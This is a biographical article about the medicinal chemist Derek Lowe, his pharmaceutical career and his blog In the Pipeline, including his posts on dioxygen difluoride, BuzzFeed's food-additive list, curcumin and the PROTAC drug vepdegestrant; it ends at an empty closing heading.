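# Derek Lowe: medicinal chemist and author of In the Pipeline

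## Training and career as a medicinal chemist

Derek Lowe is an American medicinal chemist who has worked for drug companies since 1989, designing and making molecules that might become drugs and changing them based on test results. Since 2002 he has also written *In the Pipeline*, a blog about drug discovery and the drug industry, which is why people outside chemistry know his name. Unlike most medicinal chemists, he explains the work to the public, in plain and often funny language, and he often writes about why most of it fails. Most people in the field retire without having discovered a drug that reaches the market. The medical news site STAT (2016) introduced him in an interview as "perhaps America's best-known medicinal chemist".

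A drug project usually starts with a target, the protein or other biological molecule that the drug should act on. Biologists choose a target because they have some reason to think that blocking or activating it would help with a disease. The company then tests a large collection of compounds against the target, and any that show some activity are called hits. Most hits would make bad drugs because they tend to be weak, act on many other proteins, or be destroyed by the liver within minutes. In hit-to-lead work, chemists make many close relatives of the hit, altering one part of the molecule at a time, and biologists measure each one, until the team has a compound good enough to develop further, called the lead. The team then puts the lead through more rounds of changes and tests. Much of the difficulty is that improving one property can worsen another. For example, a change that makes a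 compound bind its target more tightly may also stop it dissolving.

Preclinical research covers everything before the first dose in a person, including tests in cells and animals. Lowe wrote in a column for *Chemistry World*, the magazine of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, that compounds fail at this stage because they "bounce off cells and do nothing", cause strange changes in other organs, or never make it out of the gut. Those that pass go into clinical trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, and Phase 3 tests both in larger groups. Roughly half of drugs get through Phase 1, a third through Phase 2 and half through Phase 3, so about 9% of those that enter trials are approved. The whole process commonly takes 10 to 15 years. Medicinal chemists do most of their work before the first human trial, so they may wait years to learn whether a compound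 was any good.

### Arkansas, North Carolina and Darmstadt

Lowe comes from Harrisburg, Arkansas, and earned his BA in 1983 from Hendrix College, a liberal arts college in the same state. He had no settled plan to be a chemist. In a speech at Hendrix on the day it gave him its Odyssey Medal for research, he said that he liked science, literature and history, and decided to make science the "day job" and keep a library at home, according to the college's *Founders Day 2013* (2013). He also thanked Tom Goodwin, his organic chemistry professor, for letting him do summer research.

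That research began in 1981, when Goodwin was working on the total synthesis of maytansine, a plant compound that is toxic to dividing cells. Total synthesis means building a complicated natural molecule from simple chemicals that a laboratory can buy. In *Derek Lowe '83*, a Hendrix College alumni profile, Lowe wrote that he still remembered his first research reaction and had since made the same compound again. He thought that the technical skills had helped him in graduate school but that learning early how often research fails had mattered more.

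Lowe did his PhD in organic chemistry at Duke University in North Carolina. His project was the total synthesis of a large antibiotic molecule, and by his fourth year the route had grown past 25 consecutive steps. Lowe explains in *Overcoming a major setback showed Derek Lowe could make it* that no reaction converts all of its starting material, so some is lost at each step. If every step keeps 90%, about 7% is left after 25 steps. If every step keeps 80%, well under 1% is left. The usual remedy is to start again with more material, and Lowe did so with a bucketful.

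The first eight or ten steps worked. The next reaction had always given a poor yield and a lot of dark impurities. Late one evening he washed the crude product and ran it through a column of silica gel with solvent to separate it. The product had always come out just before the yellow material, but this time it didn't come out at all. Some time after midnight he checked his notebook and saw that he had washed the mixture with ammonium chloride, which is acidic, instead of the mildly basic sodium bicarbonate he had used on earlier runs. He had destroyed the largest batch he had ever made. He went home, and the next morning he set up an even larger run of the first step. Lowe says he became certain that morning that he would finish the degree, which he did in 1988.

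He then spent a year in Darmstadt on a fellowship from Germany's Humboldt Foundation, after which he left university research for good. The summary line of one of his columns, in Chemistry World's *All articles by Derek Lowe*, describes the move as a trade of "unusual and beautiful" for "useful", which is a fair description of how natural product chemistry and medicinal chemistry differ. A natural product chemist has to make one particular molecule, however many steps it takes, while a medicinal chemist can make anything that works and would much rather make it in five steps than 25, because there are many more versions to make.

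The industry nonetheless hired people trained in the first kind of chemistry and taught them the second on the job. A reader of the chemistry jobs blog Chemjobber mocked this practice in 2013, and another reader pointed out that Lowe had become rather critical of classic total synthesis.

### Schering-Plough and Bayer

Lowe joined Schering-Plough in New Jersey in 1989 and stayed about eight years, working on schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, according to Hendrix College's *Alumni to be Honored on Founders Day 2013* (2013). Companies publish only part of such work, and often late. The paper that best shows what Lowe's group was doing, by Greenlee, Clader and colleagues, came out in 2001, four years after he left.

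Its subject is muscarinic receptors, proteins on nerve cells that respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. People with Alzheimer's disease lose many of the cells that release acetylcholine, and a drug could compensate in two obvious ways. It could activate M1 receptors on the receiving cells, replacing the effect of the missing acetylcholine, or block M2 receptors on the releasing cells, which normally limit release, so that the remaining cells release more. Either way, the compound has to act selectively among five very similar receptors, some of which also affect the heart, gut and salivary glands.

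In 1997 Lowe moved to Bayer in Connecticut, where he spent about nine years working on diabetes, metabolic disorders and cancer. He was first author of a 2004 paper in *Bioorganic & Medicinal Chemistry Letters* on compounds that block hormone-sensitive lipase, an enzyme that breaks down stored fat and releases fatty acids into the blood. High fatty acid levels are associated with a poor response to insulin, so an inhibitor looked like a possible diabetes drug. The paper sets out a structure–activity relationship, showing which changes to the molecule strengthen or weaken its effect. The inhibitors were potent *in vitro*, on the enzyme outside any living animal. This is an early stage of drug discovery, before most of the problems that can make a compound fail would appear.

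In a 2007 Bayer paper in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, Rudolph, Esler and colleagues, including Lowe, reported on compounds that block the receptor for ghrelin, a hormone made mainly in the stomach. Ghrelin stimulates appetite and holds back the release of insulin after blood sugar rises. A compound that blocked its receptor might therefore reduce appetite and help the pancreas control blood sugar.

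The chemists started with a compound that activated the receptor, though they wanted to block it, and that animals absorbed poorly when they swallowed it. They kept its usable core, a quinazolinone (a pair of fused rings containing two nitrogen atoms), attached a piperidine (a six-membered ring with one nitrogen) and varied the groups around it. Small changes of this kind can turn an activator into a blocker, because a molecule may still fit the receptor's pocket but no longer push the protein into its active shape.

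They measured how strongly each compound bound and blocked the receptor, whether it affected other receptors, and how much of a swallowed dose reached the blood. They gave the best compounds to animals, which then ate less, lost weight and had lower blood sugar. Their blood sugar fell because they released extra insulin, but only when their blood sugar was high. This matters in a diabetes drug because a compound that triggers insulin release at any blood sugar level can drive blood sugar dangerously low.

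The team fixed both faults and saw the effects they had predicted, so the published results show a successful medicinal chemistry project. But it did not lead to a marketed drug for Lowe, and by the time the paper appeared, Bayer had closed its North American research operations and he had moved to Massachusetts.

### Vertex, the 2017 reorganisation and Novartis

Lowe worked at Vertex Pharmaceuticals, in the Boston area, from 2007, on antibacterials, antivirals and multiple sclerosis. By 2013 he belonged to a group of experienced scientists who took on so-called undruggable targets. These are proteins that matter in a disease but are hard for a small molecule to bind, often because they have no deep pocket on their surface.

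Lowe co-wrote a 2015 commentary in *Nature Chemical Biology* with Arrowsmith, Audia and many others about chemical probes, the small molecules biologists use to switch off a single protein and see what happens. A probe doesn't have to be safe or even swallowable, but it does have to be selective, because if it also hits other proteins, the biologist may credit the effect to the wrong one. *The promise and peril of chemical probes* mainly argues that poor probes, and good probes used carelessly, produce misleading results. It proposes a public guide to which probes deserve trust, open to correction by the research community. Such errors can be very expensive for a drug company, because a project built on the wrong target may run for years before a trial in patients reveals the mistake.

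Lowe left Vertex in March 2017. He wrote on his blog on March 27 that he had "parted ways" with the company and that colleagues were "going through similar experiences as things reorganize." BioCentury's *Lowe parts ways with Vertex amid reorganization* (2017) reported the announcement the next day.

Vertex's headcount rose from 1,950 at the end of 2015 to about 2,150 at the end of 2016, according to Terry (2017), *Vertex Consolidating R&D Ops in 3 Locations, Shutters Site in Canada*. In February 2017 the company decided to concentrate research in Boston, San Diego and Milton Park in England, and to close a Canadian site. FiercePharma's *Vertex to shutter Canada site, focus in on 3 hubs* reported that the closure would eliminate 70 jobs. Citing an unnamed source close to the company, it also said that between 5 and 15 longtime employees had lost their jobs in an internal reorganisation in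 Boston. Lowe, who had been a research fellow at Vertex for ten years, would fit that description, though the report did not name him.

In a 2013 journal interview, Lowe was asked for advice to people entering the pharmaceutical industry. He said he was tempted to answer "Run for your life!", in a passage reprinted in *Derek Lowe, on a career in pharma* (Chemjobber, 2013). He advised them to have skills that an employer couldn't buy more cheaply in Shanghai or Bangalore, to expect smaller companies and frequent moves, and to live somewhere with plenty of startups so that there would be another job to go to. One reader objected that being good at the work is little protection when executives reorganise a whole division out of existence. Lowe's own history gives this objection some support, since Bayer's closure did not depend on how well any one chemist was doing. His history best supports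 his advice about where to live.

Lowe next worked for Novartis, a Swiss drug company with a large research site in the Boston area. GESDA's *Derek Lowe*, a 2023 entry by a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific developments, lists him as a director in Chemical Biology Therapeutics at the company's research institutes. BIO's *Derek Lowe*, a speaker page from the American biotechnology trade association, gives essentially the same post. Chemical biology uses molecules to study how living systems work, so the job is close to the subject of the 2015 commentary.

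Lowe still does experiments, unlike many chemists of his seniority. In *Lab automation gives me more time at the top of the mountain*, he writes that a new project has him at the bench more than usual.

The bench project Lowe has described most fully did not work out. An earlier employer, which he doesn't name, had asked for unusual ideas, and he proposed using metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals built from metal ions and organic linking molecules. Makoto Fujita's group at the University of Tokyo had found that some of these crystals absorb other molecules and hold them in regular rows, so X-rays passed through the crystal reveal the structure of the absorbed molecules as well as that of the framework.

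Lowe wanted to use this method on metabolites, the altered forms of a drug that the liver produces. Chemists usually have only tiny amounts of them, and their structures are hard to predict. He got some guest molecules to line up in some crystals but never found a system that worked generally. After the founders of the field won the 2025 Nobel prize in chemistry, he wrote in Chemistry World that making the crystals was possibly the most fun he had ever had in a laboratory, and that he would be glad to fail like that again.

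### Twenty-seven years without a drug in a pharmacy

In the 2016 interview with STAT, while still at Vertex, Lowe said of his 27 years in the business, "I have never once put a drug into a pharmacy." He added, "If you want to know why your prescriptions cost so much, it's me." He was joking, but the cost of failure is real. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, attributes about 75% of the cost of developing a new drug to the candidates that fail. Companies have to recover that cost from the few that succeed.

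A rough calculation shows how ordinary Lowe's record is. If a chemist's projects send five compounds into human trials over a career, and each has a 9% chance of approval, the chance that none is approved is 0.91 to the fifth power, or 62%. With eight such compounds, at least one approval becomes more likely than not. Large research companies seem to do better than the industry average. One estimate puts their average approval rate at about 14%, which would lower the chance of five failures to 46%. Both figures treat the compounds as independent, but several may share a target and fail together, which makes a career with no approvals more likely. Many projects also never send a compound into trials.

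Success rates also depend on the disease. Lowe spent part of his first eight years working on Alzheimer's disease, for which one figure is 0.4%.

The 9% figure has been hard to improve. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 study, collected 25 publications on drugs that entered Phase 1 trials from 1963 onwards. Lowe wrote about it that July. Infinite Regress' *You can have a "fail fast" mentality*, a blogger's summary of his post, reports that the clinical failure rate, the share of drugs entering human trials that never win approval, fell to about 80% in the 1970s and 1980s but was 88% or more in every other decade. Several of the study's authors belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, so their view of the cause calls for some caution, and critics have answered that persistent failure doesn't show animal testing to be the root cause. The failure rate is much less disputed. Lowe's columns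 had long put it at 85 to 95%, and it strongly influences his later judgments of artificial intelligence.

Medicinal chemists can control only some of the reasons that drugs fail. Lack of effect accounts for over half of failures in Phases 2 and 3, and safety problems for a bit more than a quarter. A drug can act on its target exactly as its designers intended and still not help, because the target matters less in the disease than everyone had hoped. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) likewise found that biological factors are the main reasons companies report for failures. Lowe, in *Drug discovery is an inherently risky business*, compares the situation to a minefield where the only reliable way to find the mines has been to throw whole projects on top of them.

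This makes individual careers hard to judge from outside. In a Hacker News discussion of Lowe's July 2026 post, one commenter who had worked at two startups worried that when people can go a whole career without a success, it is hard to tell the capable but unlucky from the idle. Lowe's public record includes his published papers and, by 2013, more than 25 patents. Most of his other work belongs to his employers, and he doesn't write about it.

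## How In the Pipeline began and moved to Science

Lowe published his first blog post, "The Latest Thing", on 7 February 2002, while he was working at Bayer. He had been reading other people's blogs and saw how easy it was to start one, so, he told STAT, "I kind of jumped into it." In *Science AMA Series*, a record of his answers to the public's questions on Reddit, Lowe (2017) said he also started because he had always had a vivid writing style and realised he wasn't getting much out of it.

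In those days he often had to explain what a blog was, and other bloggers who linked to his expressed some surprise that anyone was writing one about science. The Reddit session billed him as the author of the oldest science blog on the internet. When a reader asked how he knew, he said it was a tough question because it depended on what counts as a blog, and that people in computing had surely been posting regularly before him.

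STAT made the narrower claim that he was the first industry insider to start a blog. Secko had called him only "one of the few industry insiders" keeping one in *The Power of the Blog*, a 2005 article in *The Scientist*. A claim to be first is almost impossible to prove, because nobody kept a full register of blogs in 2002 and many soon disappeared. Lowe was one of the first people to blog from inside the drug industry, and he has continued for more than 24 years.

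Lowe's blog was first called Lagniappe, a Louisiana word for a small extra that a shopkeeper gives a customer. A physics blogger sent readers to it under that name in Uncertain Principles' *A Gratuity or the Like* (2003). Lowe's recent posts had covered nerve agents, why everybody should learn some quantum mechanics, and microbes engineered to use 21 amino acids instead of the usual 20. The name suited a chemist who wrote about whatever interested him. By around the time Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, in the autumn of 2004, The Health Care Blog was calling the site In the Pipeline. A drug company's pipeline is the set of possible drugs it is working on, so the new name fits a narrower subject.

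### What a company scientist could write

Drug companies themselves mostly avoided blogs. In the mid-2000s MM&M, a trade magazine for drug marketers, attributed this to company lawyers' concerns about adverse events, meaning any harm that follows taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Companies must report the adverse events they learn of, so if a reader commented on a company's blog that its drug had made him ill, the company might have a legal duty to follow up. In 2007 Pharma Manufacturing described a commercial concern that one negative comment on a patient's blog could start a discussion capable of destroying a billion-dollar product.

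One industry blogger, Peter Rost, was a former Pfizer marketer who attacked the company online after it had dismissed him, when he no longer had a job there to protect. Lowe blogged while employed, with the approval of his supervisor and his employer's legal department. They probably approved the blog as a whole, since a lawyer could hardly have checked every post when Lowe wrote one almost every working day.

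In 2017 a reader asked Lowe whether an employer had ever made him change or take down anything. Lowe said none had, probably because he was careful not to be seen as a spokesman for his employer. His answer is good evidence that his employers didn't interfere, but weaker evidence that they had no effect on the blog, because he may have left out anything he knew would worry the legal department.

The main thing Lowe leaves out is his own research. In most countries a company can't patent a molecule that someone has already described in public, so a careless post could prevent his employer from patenting years of work. It could also show competitors which target the company was pursuing. He told STAT that he was doing a lot of really interesting work about which, "most frustratingly, I cannot say a word".

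He could still write about his work without giving details. Secko describes how Lowe got promising results on a new drug in June 2005, after waiting three years for them, and wrote online, "I hardly know what to do with myself." Under the rule, he couldn't disclose the compound, the target or the numbers. He also couldn't explain what went wrong afterwards, and something presumably did, because nearly 11 years later he still had no drug on the market.

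This is a loss to readers, because Lowe has seen many failures firsthand. He can still write about other people's papers, trial results and company announcements, and use what he has seen to judge whether they are likely to hold up.

Lowe also presents his opinions as personal and is careful about naming his employer, as one reader in the 2017 session noticed. This caution may have contributed to an error in Pharma Manufacturing, which called him highly respected but said he had worked for many years at Pfizer. He had actually worked at Schering-Plough and Bayer.

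To keep his opinions separate from the company's, Lowe also avoids discussing its products, even when they are in the news. In 2017 a Canadian with cystic fibrosis asked him about Orkambi, Vertex's drug for the disease. A Canadian review had recommended that public health plans not pay for it, and the patient wanted to know how governments could negotiate a fairer price and still give companies a reason to work on rare diseases. Lowe had left Vertex less than a month earlier, but he said the subject was tricky for him to discuss. He answered in general terms that solutions such as giving a drug longer protection from competing copies were probably not politically feasible, and that those that were feasible probably wouldn't solve the problem.

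He discussed other companies much more freely. In the same session he called a forthcoming Novartis trial of engineered immune cells against cancer big news for the field. He later joined Novartis, so the same caution would now apply to its drugs. Readers of an old post therefore need to know where he was working when he wrote it.

Lowe told STAT that the blog helped him as a scientist by forcing him to keep up with the literature in drug discovery and neighbouring fields. It also helped bring him to Vertex's attention before the company hired him. After he lost that job, he called the blog "a tremendous help" in making contacts and showing other companies what he could offer.

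### From Corante to Science

The blog spent years on Corante, a network of science and technology blogs. HBG Academic's *Derek B. Lowe*, a publisher's biography from that period, credits him with more than 12 years of daily writing. *Chemical space is big. Really big* (Lowe, 2015), a one-page note he submitted to a medicinal chemistry journal in late November 2014, still gave the blog's Corante address. By March 2016, when STAT interviewed him, the blog was on the website of *Science Translational Medicine*, a journal about turning laboratory findings into treatments, so it moved sometime in those 15 months or so.

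The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a non-profit society, publishes both that journal and *Science*. By April 2017 the blog was in the blogs section of *Science*'s website, where it stayed until at least April 2019. It has since moved to the main *Science* site. *In the Pipeline by Derek Lowe*, an entry in the ooh.directory blog catalogue with figures up to July 2024, lists the blog under *Science* and AAAS.

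The old posts moved too. In 2017 Lowe was linking to posts from 2008 and 2013 at the new address, and "The Latest Thing" is now on *Science*'s site. Readers can use the archive to look up what he thought of a drug or technology years before the results came in.

The catalogue entry describes the blog as "editorially independent", which ordinarily means that the author, not the publisher's editors, decides what to write. Lowe said that if he tried to live off the blog he would be "eating weeds out of the backyard", so he may receive a modest fee for it, but not a salary. He has earned his living from drug companies throughout, so his independence from *Science*'s editors doesn't make him independent of the industry he writes about.

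The name can cause confusion because Lowe has used it for several things. His 2015 note appeared in a journal under the heading "In the Pipeline", and his opinion column in *Chemistry World* is called *In the pipeline from Derek Lowe*. The column has an editor and a regular slot in the magazine, while the blog lets him respond to a paper or trial result as soon as he has read it.

### Readers and commenters

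In 2006 the blog had 3,000 to 4,000 visitors each weekday. By 2010 it was getting 15,000 to 20,000 page views on a typical weekday. In April 2017 Lowe put the figure at 20,000 to 30,000, based on Google's statistics.

The 2006 figure counts visitors and the 2010 figure counts page views, so the fivefold difference between them doesn't measure growth. If the average visitor in 2006 opened two pages, page views grew to about two and a half times their 2006 level by 2010. The 2010 and 2017 figures can be compared directly, and the midpoints of their ranges differ by about 43%. Since both ranges include 20,000, the true increase could be much smaller. The blog moved to *Science Translational Medicine* during those years, so the move doesn't seem to have transformed its readership. Lowe told STAT that he had "the same motley crowd as ever", only larger.

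Many of the blog's commenters know a great deal about drug discovery. Lowe has called the comment section a point of pride, though he said he had nothing to do with how it turned out. He told STAT that the regular commenters are very knowledgeable and "don't go around making comments about each others' mothers."

An early example concerned the argument by critics of the drug industry that American taxpayers pay for drugs twice, first by funding research through the National Institutes of Health and then by buying the results. A writer at The Health Care Blog recommended Lowe's article on the subject and the comments under it, but thought Lowe had somewhat downplayed the agency's role. The writer was also pleased that Lowe had mentioned one of the writer's own comments.

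Comments like these are useful to someone who writes quickly about fields outside his own. Medicinal chemistry touches on cell biology, statistics, patent law and much else, and no one is expert in all of it. One of Lowe's *Chemistry World* columns is about how anyone who expresses opinions risks looking a fool. On the blog, a specialist can point out a mistake beneath the post. Lowe follows new papers through a customised feed of journal abstracts but periodically falls behind, and many readers help him find subjects by emailing him papers they think he should see.

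The blog also has readers who know little chemistry. A writer for Medical Museion, a medical museum in Copenhagen, had hoped to hear from an acquaintance how drug discovery really works, but they had only exchanged pleasantries about university, and the writer learned it from Lowe's blog instead. In the 2017 Reddit session, one reader said they had started following the blog in high school and could understand more of the technical posts with each year of study. Another said they knew little chemistry beyond how cement sets.

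Lowe fits the writing around his full-time job. He told the Reddit readers that one train ride was about equal to one blog post, because he composes as he goes and types quickly. ooh.directory lists his pace as roughly four posts a week. Its monthly counts add up to 354 posts between July 2022 and July 2024, with none in July and August 2023, which may be a fault in the data. Without those two months, he averaged about three and a half posts a week, somewhat fewer than in the Corante years, when he wrote daily. Three posts from the summer of 2024 ran to 727, 1,261 and 651 words. If those are typical, he was writing about 3,000 words a week for the blog. He was still posting in July 2026.

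## Lowe's writing on chemistry and the drug industry

Two of Lowe's posts that spread well beyond his usual readers were about an explosive compound and a list of food additives.

### Dioxygen difluoride

"Things I Won't Work With" is a series of posts about compounds Lowe considers too dangerous or unpleasant to handle. On 23 February 2010 he wrote about dioxygen difluoride, a molecule with two oxygen atoms in the middle and a fluorine atom at each end. Chemists sometimes write it as FOOF.

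Fluorine takes electrons from almost everything it touches and forms very strong bonds with hydrogen, carbon and most metals, but its bonds to oxygen in this compound are weak. The fluorine therefore reacts with almost anything nearby, giving off a great deal of heat, and the leftover oxygen helps the rest burn.

The compound is also alarming to make. Gizmodo, which used Lowe's name for it, "Satan's kimchi", reported that the chemist A. G. Streng made it with a heating block at 700 degrees. The heat splits fluorine molecules into single atoms, which can combine with oxygen. The chemist has to chill the product immediately, or it falls apart.

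The website Fourmilab has an essay based on Lowe's series that quotes some of the experiments. When a chemist added one drop of the compound to liquid methane at 90 kelvin (about −183 °C), it burst into white flame. Adding 0.2 millilitres to 0.5 millilitres of methane caused a violent explosion. The compound also exploded on contact with frozen alcohol. Chemists often cool a mixture to control a reaction, because most reactions nearly stop at such temperatures, but this compound still reacts violently.

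Lowe's jokes often make the reader picture the person doing the experiment. The Fourmilab essay borrows one he made about a different compound, in which he offers to shake the hand of whoever measured one of its properties, "assuming he has one left." The joke depends on the reader realizing that someone had to handle a sample to measure it. Readers can also picture the danger of measuring the boiling point of dioxygen difluoride, which chemists have calculated at about −57 °C but nobody has measured because the compound explodes first.

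In a *Chemistry World* column on fluorine, Lowe says that he has never used the pure gas, which can be an explosive hazard, and will leave it to those who love it. He adds that medicinal chemists value organofluorines, in which the fluorine is attached to carbon. This bond is so strong that chemists can put fluorine in a medicine, often to slow the liver's breakdown of the drug.

The post continued to attract new readers. Randall Munroe cited it in April 2013 in *What If?*, a web series that answers absurd questions with real physics. Gizmodo published its article because readers had mentioned the compound in comments on an earlier piece. The article dated Streng's work to 1932, about three decades too early.

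### Eight toxic foods

In June 2013 the website BuzzFeed published a list of eight foods that Americans eat and other countries ban. Lowe replied on 21 June with "Eight Toxic Foods: A Little Chemical Education".

One item on the list was brominated vegetable oil (BVO), which soft-drink makers used to stop citrus flavouring from floating to the top of the bottle. BVO is vegetable oil that has been reacted with bromine, whose heavy atoms make the oil denser. According to the list, as quoted in Washington Monthly (2013), bromine is used to stop "CARPETS FROM CATCHING ON FIRE", so drinking it might be unwise. The list also linked the oil to organ damage, birth defects, schizophrenia and hearing loss.

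This confuses an element with its compounds. Pure bromine is a corrosive liquid, and Lowe himself called it a "hideously toxic substance", according to Allison Aubrey's NPR report *Our Beef With BuzzFeed's Viral Article On 8 Dangerous Foods* (Vermont Public, 2013). In the oil, the bromine atoms are bonded to fat molecules, and the product behaves quite differently.

BuzzFeed made the same mistake about bromate, a bread additive, saying that it came from the same harmful chemical as the oil. Nosowitz (2013) quoted Lowe's answer in the *Popular Science* article *Chemist Says BuzzFeed Article About Food Chemistry Has "Serial Stupidities"*. By that reasoning, Lowe wrote, strychnine and heroin come from the same harmful chemicals as amino acids and B vitamins, namely carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. He added that hydrogen blew up the Hindenburg. His argument shows that BuzzFeed gave a bad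 reason for avoiding bromate, but only tests of bromate can show whether it is safe.

Lowe also objected that the list did not account for dose. In one report of harm, a man with headaches and fatigue had been drinking two to four litres of soda a day, which would contain roughly 30 to 60 milligrams of BVO at the American legal limit of 15 parts per million. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later estimated that the average American consumed about 5 milligrams a day, so he may have been taking in six to twelve times as much.

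Reporters largely deferred to Lowe. Washington Monthly left the "comprehensive takedown" to him. Boing Boing (2013) summarised his verdict on the list's eight items: one was hardly used any more, another had left the market two years earlier, two sounded frightening only to people who had failed chemistry, and the list greatly overstated the risks of the other four. ACSH, an advocacy group, called him a friend in its article *Derek Lowe debunks viral food and chemicals article*.

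Aubrey did her own checking because BuzzFeed had linked to one of her articles to support a claim about arsenic in chicken feed. That article had reported that the manufacturer withdrew the arsenic-based drug in 2011. BuzzFeed then removed the link and posted a correction saying that some of the linked studies concerned "unrelated issues". Aubrey replied that her article was on the subject but didn't support the claim. By then more than four million people had opened the list. Lowe published a follow-up, "Eight Toxic Foods: The Aftermath", on 24 June, the same day as her report.

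Eleven years later the FDA banned the oil. According to its final rule in the Federal Register (2024), BVO had been permitted only provisionally since 1970. That year the agency stopped treating it as generally safe. Drinks then contained about 150 parts per million, and the agency allowed a tenth of that while companies did longer studies. It meant the arrangement to last three years, then extended it indefinitely. In 2014, a year after Lowe's post, the agency reviewed the evidence and found no sign of a health threat at the permitted level, but many of the studies were poor and hadn't established a safe level for long-term use.

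Government scientists then ran new studies in rats, at doses closer to what people actually consume, and published them in 2022. Male rats had thyroid changes at every dose. Brominated fats built up in the heart, liver and body fat, and the FDA estimated that they could remain for up to 587 days after the rats stopped eating the oil. The FDA couldn't work out a safe level from these results, so it withdrew permission to use BVO from 2 August 2024 and gave companies a year to comply. When it announced the decision, the FDA (2024) noted that few American drinks still contained BVO.

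The ban doesn't support BuzzFeed's argument about carpets, because the FDA acted on thyroid effects and accumulation. The legal test is whether there is a "reasonable certainty of no harm", so the agency didn't have to show that the oil had made anyone ill. But the rat studies do weaken the reassurance about dose. If the body stores a substance in fat for more than a year instead of clearing it quickly, small daily amounts add up, and comparing daily intakes can mislead.

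Lowe was outside his specialism here. His point about chemical identity required only chemistry, and it has held up. Toxicologists hadn't yet done the studies needed to determine whether small amounts are safe over many years.

The FDA is now reviewing more of the additives on BuzzFeed's list. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Opens Safety Review of Synthetic Food Preservative BHA* reported in February 2026 that the agency was reconsidering BHA, which it had regarded as safe since 1958, although the National Toxicology Program had called it a likely human carcinogen. The FDA has since asked for evidence on two others, the preservative BHT and the dough conditioner azodicarbonamide. A review isn't a finding of harm, and the FDA may still decide that any of the three is safe.

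### Curcumin

"Curcumin Will Waste Your Time", published on 12 January 2017, was much closer to Lowe's daily work. Researchers had reported that curcumin, the main yellow compound in turmeric, acted on a great many targets and might treat many diseases. Medicinal chemists, who have to decide which active compounds deserve years of work, see such broad activity as a warning sign, even though it made curcumin look like an excellent starting point for a drug.

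In a typical first test of a compound, a scientist mixes it with a protein and a reagent that glows when the protein is working. If the glow fades, the compound counts as a hit. But the glow can fade even if the compound hasn't blocked the protein. Curcumin is strongly coloured and fluorescent, so it can absorb light from the reagent or add light of its own. It is chemically reactive, so it can attach to many proteins indiscriminately. It also breaks down in water, so the scientist may be measuring the effect of something else.

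None of these effects depends much on which protein is being tested, so the compound can seem active in many tests, and each laboratory may believe it has discovered something about its own disease. Chemists call such molecules pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. They can catch them by repeating the test with a different detection method. They can also make close relatives of the molecule and see whether activity rises and falls in a sensible pattern, as it usually does when a compound really fits a pocket on its target.

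Without such checks, false results make each other seem more credible. A hundred papers testing curcumin on a hundred targets may all contain the same error, yet they look like a hundred separate reasons to take it seriously.

Most of the detailed evidence is in *The Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Curcumin* (2017), an 18-page review in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* that came out the same month as Lowe's post. According to the review, curcumin's apparent activity, which was probably false, had led to more than 120 clinical trials of it and related compounds, and no double-blind, placebo-controlled trial had succeeded. The review also describes curcumin as unstable and poorly bioavailable, so little of a swallowed dose reaches the bloodstream in usable form. Even if some of the laboratory results were genuine, the compound would have trouble reaching the tissue where it was supposed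 to work.

Lowe's post had no peer review, but in this case readers could check it against a paper that did.

The supplement industry objected to the review and the publicity around it. Nutraceuticals World's *Scientists Respond to Coverage of Curcumin* (2017) reported that the chief science officer of an American herbal trade association thought several publications, including *Time*, had misinterpreted the paper. In NutraIngredients' *Experts hit back at 'inaccurate headlines' after review questions curcumin* (2017), an industry representative said the review focused on the negative and gave too little attention to research showing benefits, but he welcomed its suggestion that future work look at turmeric as a whole. Bahadori and Demiray (2017) also replied to the review in *A Realistic View on "The Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Curcumin"*, published in *ACS Medicinal Chemistry Letters*,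 whose editorial board Lowe has served on.

Lowe was warning chemists about curcumin as the starting point for a drug. Curcumin can fail without settling whether turmeric has any effect, but that does little to support curcumin in that role. A defender would need to show that its activity still appears when the test method changes, and then that enough of it gets into the body to produce that activity.

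### Vepdegestrant

Lowe can also be lukewarm about a drug that works. On 1 May 2026 the FDA approved vepdegestrant, a breast cancer pill from Arvinas and Pfizer sold as Veppanu. It was the first approved PROTAC, or proteolysis-targeting chimera. Lowe called the drug a qualified success in a post that month.

A PROTAC gets rid of its target protein, whereas an ordinary drug blocks a protein only while attached to it. AACR's *First-in-class Protein Degrader Approved for ESR1-mutated Breast Cancer* describes a PROTAC as a two-headed molecule. One head binds the target and the other binds part of the system that cells use to mark proteins for disposal. This holds the two close together, so the cell marks the target and breaks it down. The drug then comes loose and can do the same to another copy. In principle, the method could also work on some of the "undruggable" targets that Lowe's group at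 Vertex took on.

PROTACs are bulky because they are two drug-like molecules joined together, and bulky molecules are often absorbed poorly from the gut into the blood. Chemists still managed to make the PROTAC vepdegestrant a pill, which patients take once a day with food.

The drug targets the oestrogen receptor, which drives the growth of many breast cancers. The main trial, VERITAC-2, compared the drug with fulvestrant, an older injection that also reduces the amount of receptor. The patients' cancers had grown despite earlier hormonal treatment. Some had mutations in *ESR1*, the gene for the receptor. These mutations can keep the receptor switched on without oestrogen.

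Oncology Pipeline lists the trial as a failure in the full group of patients and a success in those with *ESR1* mutations. In the patients with mutations, the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 2.9 months longer on vepdegestrant than on fulvestrant. Blopig's *A first for PROTACs* (2026) called this result "modest but successful". Tumours responded in 19% of these patients on vepdegestrant and 4% on fulvestrant, according to *FDA Approves Vepdegestrant for Metastatic ER-Positive Breast Cancer*. Under the FDA label, doctors should therefore test patients' blood for the mutation before prescribing the drug. BioPharm International (2026) reported that it was still too early to say whether patients live longer.

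These results support both halves of Lowe's verdict. The mechanism works in people and helps some of them, which was not certain for a new kind of molecule. But the trial doesn't show that destroying the receptor this way is better than using a simpler pill against it. Oncology Pipeline's comparison lists gains for two such pills, 1.7 months for imlunestrant in patients with the mutation and 3.5 months for camizestrant in a broader group. The trials enrolled different patients, so ranking the drugs would require a direct comparison.

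Arvinas was more enthusiastic, calling the approval "a transformative moment" in a statement quoted by PharmaVoice and saying that it strengthened the company's confidence in its other projects. The next month Arvinas and Pfizer licensed the worldwide rights to another company, according to Rigel's *PROteolysis TArgeting Chimera (PROTAC)*. Companies don't usually license out the worldwide rights to a drug they expect to sell very well.

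### Lowe's standing as a commentator

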